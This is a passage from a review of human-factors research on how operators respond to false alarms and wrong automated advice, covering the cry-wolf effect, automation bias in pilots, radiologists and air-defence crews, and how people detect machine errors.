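This is linear in r, so it is lowest when the operator answers either every alarm or none. Which is better depends on the losses, as it does when setting a detector's threshold. If M is ten times R, answering every alarm leads to a smaller loss as long as more than one alarm in eleven is real.

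The argument assumes that the consequences of answering or ignoring an alarm stay constant and that the operator has no other information. Neither is guaranteed outside the laboratory. Answering an alarm is more disruptive when the operator is in the middle of something difficult, so it can be sensible to answer alarms in quiet moments and let others go. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms may have picked the quarter that looked worst on another screen. An operator who never answers will not find out that an engineer has repaired the detector. A response rate that matches the alarm's reliability is therefore a clear mistake only when the operator has no way to choose between alarms and no reason to keep testing the system.

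### False alarms also damage trust in silence

According to Meyer's analysis, false alarms should reduce only compliance, so operators would respond more slowly when an alarm sounds. Misses should reduce only reliance, so operators would keep checking the raw readings while the system is silent, and their other work would suffer.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because students had to work out its value and compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. After practice, each student completed 80 trials, and the system failed in half of them. One group had no automated aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids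 that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told both of these groups which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Tracking error before any alarm or failure | Detection of failures (d′) | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
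| Always right | 98 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| 32 false alarms | 243 | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| 32 misses | 182 | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

(Dixon and colleagues print the first two tracking figures the other way round, but they describe the perfect aid as the better of the two, so their text has probably swapped them.)

Misses had the predicted effect. Students whose aid missed failures answered its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid, but they didn't assume all was well when it was silent. They caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, and their tracking was worse than with a perfect aid.

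False alarms hurt performance more than predicted. Students took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet their tracking was significantly worse than with a perfect aid, even in trials with no alarm and no failure. False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, as they did in the luggage-screening experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues.

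One reason, Dixon and colleagues suggest, may be that an operator recognises a false alarm at once but may discover a miss late or never, so false alarms could lower trust in the whole system. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the interruptions alone disturbed the tracking, because the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with misses heard eight. The groups were also small, with eight students in each before the researchers excluded one from the miss group.

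Eye movements show a similar pattern. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, gave participants in a drone simulator either no aid, a perfect aid or one of two aids that were 60 per cent reliable. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to support strong claims.

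But distrust doesn't always hurt other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while an alert warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the alert gave more false warnings, the pilots complied with it less, but their tracking improved. A person who distrusts an alarm can check it more often, which takes time from other work, or stop attending to it, which frees time. Only the person who keeps checking is likely to catch a real event, but an experimenter who measures only how fast people respond to alarms can't tell which of the two they are doing.

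### Is there a reliability below which an alarm is worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined about 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. On their fitted line, people did worse with an aid than without one if its reliability was below about 70 per cent. Reliability mattered more under heavy workload. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports another meta-analysis, done for the US aviation regulator. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li) cites a 2013 paper by Rein's group for a figure of 67 per cent.

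The two estimates are close, but neither should be used as a general limit. Reliability in this research usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, counting silence as a judgement. The detector in the previous section's worked example was right in 99 per cent of a million cases, far above 70 per cent, although only 1 per cent of its alarms were true. A detector that never sounded would have been right in 99.99 per cent of the same cases while missing every real event. A limit near 70 per cent makes more sense in laboratory tasks where events are common, and the operator of a rare-event detector can't apply it to the share of alarms that are true.

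Even with common events, the kind of error matters. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both imperfect aids were 60 per cent reliable. Students whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures also scored lower than the unaided group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The limit should also depend on how good the operator is without help. An aid that is right 70 per cent of the time may be valuable to someone who would otherwise guess, but an expert would do better to ignore it. People often make this choice badly. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones with an alarm system that was either better at the task than they were (right 90 per cent of the time)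 or worse (70 per cent). The students relied too little on the better system and followed the worse one. Telling them after every decision whether they had been right improved their use of the better system but did not stop them from following the worse one.

This behaviour helps explain how an aid can be worse than none. Operators could ignore a poor aid and lose nothing, but they tend to give it some weight. They also make poor use of good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants worked with a fairly accurate aid (d′ of 3) that stated how certain it was. They combined its advice with their own judgement so poorly that their results came close to those of the least efficient model the researchers considered. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

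### Nurses and air traffic controllers

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for the cry-wolf effect in a children's hospital. They filmed nurses at work and judged which alarms had called for action. 87 per cent of the clinical alarms in intensive care needed no action, as did 99 per cent of those on the ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

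The cry-wolf effect predicts this, but a nurse who has had 80 alarms in two hours may simply be further behind on other work than one who has had ten. In a larger study (2017), the same group found that nurses responded faster to a patient whose earlier alarms had required intervention. This suggests that nurses learn whose alarms are worth answering, though they may also hurry because they know the patient is sicker.

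A study of air traffic controllers had a different result. Their radar system raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. It measured responses by whether, and how quickly, an aircraft changed course after the alert. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond to them more slowly, and their aircraft didn't lose the required separation more often. In many cases the controllers had acted before the alert sounded.

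With only five facilities, the comparison could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect. Slightly more than half of the alerts were also true, a far higher share than on a hospital ward. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated higher nuisance rates at American en-route centres, 62 per cent for conflict alerts and 91 per cent for low-altitude warnings. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so they may have counted some ignored true alerts as nuisances. The estimates therefore can't show whether controllers ignore true alerts.

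Diack and colleagues found a much worse system in West African upper airspace. Over 11 months in 2023, it raised 315 conflict alerts, and three experienced controllers judged that only two were true. In 229 cases, the system treated one aircraft as two in the same place because it failed to merge the radar position with the position the aircraft transmitted. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

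No incident followed from any of these alerts. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, and the other seven said they simply inhibited it. Nineteen also reported a higher workload, and ten a poorer grasp of the traffic situation. These are self-reports, and Diack and colleagues did not time anyone's responses. Still, like the laboratory participants, some controllers checked more and others ignored the alarm. The seven who inhibit alerts would presumably notice a true one later than the others, unless they had already seen the conflict on the radar.

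### Why the cry-wolf effect comes and goes

Air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert with a glance at their screen. Watching the aircraft is their main job, so they often already know about a conflict when they get the alert. A nurse who hears a monitor in another room has to walk there to check, which interrupts the care of another patient.

In the experiments described in the first section, Manzey and colleagues directly tested how the ability to check alarms affects people's responses. When participants had no way to check and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most of them left a substantial number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically when participants could look at the underlying data, even if checking took more effort, but a heavy workload from other tasks changed the result. These findings fit the difference between controllers and nurses fairly well,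 though no one has tested whether swapping their working conditions would change their behaviour.

People's response to a false alarm also depends on whether they can see why the system raised it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites driving research that distinguishes false alarms, which have no apparent reason, from unnecessary alarms, which have a reason drivers can see. A warning about a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb would be an unnecessary alarm. Unnecessary alarms reduced drivers' compliance less than false alarms did, and drivers rated systems that produced them more favourably. The West African controllers understood one cause of their false alerts. If they closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, the system could raise an alert about that aircraft and another one entering, even when the two were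 properly separated vertically. A controller who has just closed a record can recognise this alert as false and has no reason to doubt the next one.

Knowing what causes false alerts can also make people careless, because they may attribute a true alert to the same cause. The controller who has closed a record and sees the expected alert still has to confirm that the two aircraft are 1,000 feet apart.

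### Telling people how often the system is wrong

If operators learn an alarm's reliability slowly and imperfectly from experience, a manager could tell them how reliable it is. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Half of the images contained a digitally added mine. In some blocks, software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers used two settings, both correct in 83 per cent of images but with different mixes of errors. At one setting, the software raised false alarms in 12 per cent of the mine-free images and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the other, it raised false alarms in 24 per cent and missed five mines. The researchers told only one of two groups which setting was in use.

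The informed group trusted the software more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily at the setting where the software did too. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, since more false alarms made the uninformed participants more willing to say "mine". This may be because most of the alarms were true (87 per cent at the lower setting and 79 per cent at the higher one, calculated from the numbers of hits and false alarms). The participants were also novices who got no feedback during these blocks, so they had little chance to learn which alarms were false.

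The information did not help anyone find mines. The two groups were about equally good at telling mines from other objects. With the higher false-alarm setting, they did worse than in their second block without the software. Average accuracy was 84 per cent in that block, 81 per cent with the lower setting and 82 per cent with the higher one. The software was 83 per cent reliable, well above the supposed limit of 70 per cent, but it did not help them once they had practised, because by then they were about as accurate as it was.

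The instructions may have contributed to the problem. The script told participants to expect false alarms in 24 or 12 per cent of "the trials", but those were percentages of the mine-free images, and the figures for all images were 12 and 6 per cent. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future researchers instead tell participants the positive predictive value, which a person needs to decide whether to believe a rectangle.

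### Two driving studies from 2026

Cars can warn drivers that an ambulance is coming up behind them. The warning depends on the ambulance's most probable route, so if the ambulance takes another route, the driver gets a false alarm. Weibull and colleagues put 80 drivers in a motorway simulator and gave each three warnings, one of which was false. The false warning came first for one group and second for the other. The researchers measured how many seconds each driver delayed the ambulance by failing to move over.

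When the first true warning came, drivers who had already had a false one held up the ambulance for an average of 8.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers with no earlier warning. By the last warning, when everyone had experienced one true and one false warning, the two groups averaged 4.0 and 3.6 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A single false alarm therefore seems to have worsened drivers' responses when it was all they knew about the system, and one true alarm was enough to reverse much of that effect. Part of the first difference may have another explanation, which is that some of the drivers who began with a false warning were less alert. They met their first ambulance about eight minutes later, in a drive that several participants found boring after 20 minutes. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false warnings probably matters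 more than their order.

Song and Wolfe's own results fit less well with a simple link between reliability and response. They showed drivers short clips of real dashcam footage and asked them to spot hazards, with beeps as warnings. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and the system missed 20 per cent of the hazards but never gave a false alarm. Drivers located hazards faster when they heard a beep, even if it came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared.

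In the second experiment, half of the clips contained no hazard, and the beep could be false. The system was right in 80 per cent of clips for one group of 24 drivers and in only 50 per cent for another 24, which made it useless to the second group. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately with the beep than without it. If people adjusted their responses to reliability, as Bliss's students did, the first group should have gained something, because four in five of its beeps were true. Drivers still heard the beep, since they were quicker to report that a clip had been safe after a false one.

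False alarms are only one possible reason. Song and Wolfe had also reduced the share of clips that contained hazards from all to half. Their participants could see the road and located hazards correctly about 93 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. A tired or distracted driver might have benefited. Song and Wolfe note that their participants heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, while participants in several simulator studies that found little harm heard eight or fewer. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they give up on a system, but they did not vary the number separately to test this.

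In one simulator study, drivers whose oversensitive collision warning gave false alarms had learned to ignore it, so they were less affected when it failed to warn them of a real danger.

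## Why do people believe a false report when other evidence contradicts it?

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed about two dozen airline pilots in a flight simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine's gauges stayed normal, and none of the other usual signs of a fire appeared. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), says that all of them did.

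The pilots said afterwards that a fire message alone is not enough to establish a fire, so they had broken their own rule. About two-thirds of them also remembered at least one confirming sign that the simulator had never shown. These false memories are hard to interpret because a pilot may have glanced at the gauges and seen what he expected, or he may never have looked and later remembered signs that usually accompany a fire.

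The pilots had some reason to shut the engine down, since an airliner can fly on one engine and an engine fire can destroy the plane. As in the earlier cases where missing a real problem could do serious harm, a pilot who can only obey or ignore the message should obey it even if a fire is unlikely. But these pilots could also spend a few seconds comparing the message with the other instruments. The puzzle is why they either didn't make that comparison or didn't change their minds because of it.

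### An unreliable aid and perfect gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this question in a laboratory experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. For half the students, an automated aid announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

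The experimenters made the aid err 12 times. It stayed silent during six events, and in six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the first row and the totals, and the rest follows from her other figures.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
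| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They also overlooked 41 per cent of the events that the aid missed, while students without an aid overlooked 3 per cent of the same events.

Students with the aid did better overall because it prevented more errors than it caused (bottom row). This benefit depended on the aid rarely failing. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it got about one event in five wrong.

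These students averaged 88.7, and they would have scored 88 by following the aid blindly, so also having perfect gauges barely improved their scores.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka and her colleagues tried several ways of getting people to check an automated aid's instructions. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. In training, one group was told that they could check the instructions, a second was told that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Only the third kind of training significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions, and nothing reduced omission errors. The third group followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 in the group told that they must check and 3.8 in the group told that they could.

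Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results agree if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained group followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. But a short explanation reduced how often people followed wrong instructions by about a third, a useful improvement that is easy to miss if the conclusion is read to mean that training doesn't help.

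### Why people stop looking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed how checking declines over time. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated every ten minutes between about 56 and 88 per cent for others.

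Participants caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. The difference emerged after some 20 minutes, which suggests that people take time to stop checking. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the system's reliability varied. The low detection rate in the first experiment therefore depended on participants having other tasks to do, and boredom or a dislike of monitoring can't fully explain it.

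These were silent failures rather than false reports, but they matter here because a person who has stopped reading the gauges also has no evidence to contradict a false alarm.

Parasuraman and Manzey built this into a general account of complacency and automation bias. A person has limited attention and several tasks that need it. The automated task seems to be going well, so their attention drifts to the tasks they do by hand. The machine is usually right, and each time the person skips a check without harm, the next one becomes a little easier to skip. When the machine makes an error, the person either has not looked at the contrary evidence or has looked without taking it in.

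That last possibility makes the account harder to test, because it covers people who looked as well as people who didn't. Some direct evidence supports it, though. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing them, but they still missed failures. In later experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch recorded which readings people opened before accepting a computer's diagnosis. Some people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening every reading they needed to expose it.

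### What happens when people have both sources in front of them

Skitka tried to separate people who don't check from people who check but discount what they find, by removing the need to look. Seventy students imagined that they were pilots who had just heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student made this decision 18 times. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied, and the airport was either near or far.

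The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that people in her simulator had acted without consulting the gauges, rather than weighing them and finding them less convincing than the computer.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. The participants only imagined a cockpit, so they had no target to track, and they were told how reliable each instrument was, which few real operators are. The study shows that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when both are presented together. It can't show that the simulator students failed to look, and the life-support experiments suggest that some people do look and still make mistakes.

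In two more of Skitka's scenarios, people tended to side with whichever source reported trouble, whether or not it was the computer, a result she had only half expected. In one, 61 students played the supervisor of a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated overheating while the computer found no fault. Students followed the computer in about 68 per cent of their choices when it reported the problem, and followed the gauges in about 69 per cent when the gauges indicated it (both figures calculated from her average scores).

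People's preference for acting was stronger if failing to shut down could release radioactivity. They also preferred to act in a scenario about an overheating car, but only when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood. So people tended to act when doing so carried little risk or when doing nothing could be disastrous.

This makes the engine-fire study harder to interpret. Only the false message required action, so a pilot with no special trust in computers might still have believed it over the normal gauges. Pilots might have shut down the engine just as often if a gauge had falsely indicated a fire and the computer had detected no problem. Mosier and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that pilots act on a false alarm despite contrary instruments, but weaker evidence that they do so because the alarm comes from a computer.

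### Trust, effort, responsibility and good sense

The simplest rival to the attentional account is that people trust the machine too much. In Skitka's first experiment, students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate did follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Those who thought that it gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer (−0.44). (Skitka's summary of the second correlation gets the direction wrong at one point, but her table is clear.)

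Yet the students as a group underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. They thought that nearly one instruction in five was wrong and knew that the gauges were always right, so they had good reason to check. Trust seems to affect which people check more than others, but it can't explain why the whole group checked so little.

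People may instead follow the aid to save effort. If so, they should perform better on other tasks or find the work easier, but in Skitka's experiment, students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it and rated the work as equally difficult. They could still have saved effort and used it to rest. The effort of checking clearly mattered in the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues described earlier, where a heavier workload from other tasks changed how people used the underlying data. Effort and attention are also hard to tell apart, since a check that takes attention from another task counts as effort by most definitions.

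A third explanation is that people feel less responsible once a machine shares the job. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer aids could weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. Skitka asked her students whether the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility, and their agreement correlated with following wrong instructions more strongly (0.66) than anything else she measured. However, she asked after the flights, so students who had gone along with the aid all session may have been describing their behaviour rather than its cause.

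The pairs of students provide a better test. In the second experiment, students followed about 54 per cent of the wrong instructions on average. If both members of a pair checked independently, and either could stop the other from pressing the wrong button, the pair should follow only about 29 per cent (0.54 × 0.54). Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals. Each member of a pair may have left the checking to the other, as people in groups often do. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the attentional account predicts the same result.

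In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different parts of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. This is the strongest evidence that responsibility matters, because the experimenters assigned it themselves. Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference between professional pilots they had made accountable and those they hadn't, which may be because airline pilots already answer for their decisions. Pilots who felt more accountable did make fewer errors, but conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check more.

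The last rival is the most awkward, because it denies that there is much to explain. If a machine is usually right, following it without checking may be good sense. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check. Let w be the chance that a report is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the loss from acting on a wrong report and k the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

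w × d × L > k

If an aid is wrong 6 per cent of the time and checking the gauges always exposes the error, a student should check only if a wrong button press is more than about 17 times as bad as a glance away from the target. Skitka told her students to be accurate but didn't set a penalty for wrong presses or for glances away, so her error counts alone can't prove that they checked too little.

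The engine fire is a clearer case. Checking takes seconds, and not checking could mean losing a working engine. Even if only one fire message in 1,000 were false, checking would be worthwhile as long as losing the engine needlessly was more than 1,000 times as bad as the brief delay. The pilots also said that the message was not enough, which counts against the idea that following it was a sensible policy they had adopted. Part of Moray's objection still holds, because any policy short of checking everything will lead to occasional commission errors, and an experimenter who plants the errors will always find some.

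These explanations are compatible with each other. The attentional account best explains the results that the others leave unexplained, especially the near-perfect monitoring in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's second experiment, when participants had no other tasks. It explains less well why people believe a false report when they have only one task and can see all the evidence.

### Radiologists with the image in front of them

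Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied a similar situation in medical diagnosis rather than live monitoring, where people could check a machine's report about an image against the image itself. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The suggested ratings were correct for the first ten images, presumably enough to establish that the system was good. They were wrong for 12 of the next 40.

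| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have judged its newest radiologists to be as good as its best. The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, but they still made the wrong call more than half the time. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

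The last column, however, shows that the inexperienced radiologists did not simply copy the system's suggestions. Had they copied every one, they would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70 per cent, but they were right on only 62 per cent. They overruled about a fifth of the correct suggestions, and when a suggestion was wrong, they usually failed to find the correct answer. They had trouble telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, and paying more attention to an image would not help a reader who can't judge it well.

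A suggestion can also change what a radiologist sees in an image. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories takes judgement, and a radiologist who is unsure between two may reasonably treat a second opinion as evidence. This explanation less clearly applies to the pilots, whose gauges were not ambiguous.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, appraised nine studies of doctors who use AI, including an automation-bias experiment in mammography. He treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, and concludes that the existing studies do not establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts. One reason for caution is that 30 per cent of the AI's suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product.

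Results look better in actual screening. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening supported by AI. Among the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. If radiologists had often believed the AI's false findings, we would expect a higher rate in the AI group. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 under standard reading. The trial can't show how radiologists responded to each wrong suggestion, and they may have accepted some false findings while avoiding other mistakes they would have made alone.

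### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile.

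In the Tornado case, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The crew also had little other evidence. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had no direct link to the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

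In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the war the designers had in mind, in which many missiles would arrive at once and operators would have no time to deliberate. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Because there were far more friendly flights than missiles, the base-rate problem described earlier applied, and a false alarm could kill a friendly aircrew.

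The Hornet case is less clearly a matter of belief. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander gave an order to get the launchers ready, and because the system was in an automatic mode, it fired without a separate order to engage. The people involved believed the report of a missile, but they had not knowingly decided to shoot at it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the causes of automation bias into user, technical design and organisation. Most of what went wrong with the Patriots falls under design and organisation. An operator who has a minute, no second source and instructions to trust the machine will probably fire, however attentive he is. The shootings differ from the engine-fire experiment because the pilots had gauges that contradicted the message, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had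 little more than the lack of a reply, which seemed to confirm the threat.

### People also reject correct advice

People also make the opposite error and reject a correct report. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

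Kahn and colleagues compared how often people make each error. They gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to members of the public in nine countries. They also used data from the 702 people in that earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer.

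The researchers focused on the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice themselves, and on trials where the AI contradicted the first answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the AI disagreed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Participant accepted wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Participant rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, by about five to one among the public and eleven to one among the cadets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe whatever a machine tells them.

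Each percentage is a share of all disagreements, including those in which that particular error was impossible. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. "Rejected" means only that the participant kept the first answer, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge could reflect distrust of the AI or simply confidence in one's own judgement. For many members of the public, such confidence was misplaced. In the practice round, which had no time limit, the public were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and the cadets 77 per cent.

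Whether people answer before or after hearing from the machine may matter more than how rarely its advice is wrong. These participants committed to an answer before they heard from the AI, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. The pilots and Skitka's students heard from the machine first. Answering first could well make people stubborn, which would protect them against false reports but also make true ones easier to dismiss. None of these studies compared the two orders directly, so this is a guess, but it would explain why their results seem to contradict each other.

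Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI adviser than for a human analyst. But the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but their analysis gives little support for the role of AI exposure. Once they accounted for which group a person was in, neither background in AI nor beliefs about AI significantly predicted whether that person would follow wrong advice. Average trust in AI was also nearly the same in the two groups (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1). The groups differed in many other ways, including nationality and sex, and the public took the test three years before the cadets, so we can't tell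 from this study why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Who is more likely to be misled, and when

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published since 2015. They conclude that several factors contribute to automation bias besides overtrust and limited attention. These are professional expertise, knowledge of AI, how trust develops over time, how difficult the output is to verify, and how complex any explanation the system offers is.

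The evidence that expertise protects people from believing false reports is mixed. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but almost all the professional pilots shut down a healthy engine. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. One plausible explanation is that expertise helps when the evidence is hard to judge, as it is with a mammogram. Pilots need little skill to see that an engine gauge is normal, so more expertise won't help those who don't check it.

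General knowledge of AI seems less useful than its advocates hope. Besides the West Point result, Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Skitka had more success with narrower training, in which her students were told which two errors they were about to make and how to avoid each one.

The difficulty of checking a report is the explanation that fits most of the experiments, but it doesn't fit Skitka's, where students could quickly read the gauges on the same screen as the false instruction. People can skip even an easy check if nothing prompts them at the right time, and the word "Verify" evidently stopped working as a prompt when it appeared beside every instruction, true or false.

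People are also more likely to believe a false report from a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found the same difference in 1993. This is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Engineers who remove most of a system's false alarms should therefore expect operators to question the remaining ones less.

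## How does an operator find out that a report is false?

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had gauges that contradicted the fire message. Other operators have spotted such a contradiction within a minute. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) reviews research on how people deal with a machine's mistakes and divides the process into noticing the error, understanding it and correcting it. When Buckley played the video from her camera, she noticed that there were no flames, understood that the software had misread some brake lights, and no longer had any reason to call the fire brigade.

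McBride and colleagues divide the factors that affect these steps into automation, person, task and "emergent" variables. Emergent variables arise when the other three kinds combine. Workload can be thought of as emergent because the same alarm is more work for a novice with four other tasks than for an expert with no other tasks.

To notice that a report is false, an operator needs evidence that contradicts it. The system has to provide that evidence, for example by showing the raw sensor readings beside the computer's conclusion. The operator also needs time to look at the readings and has to know what they would look like during a real event. High reliability makes errors harder to notice, a problem that the literature review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls the "automation conundrum".

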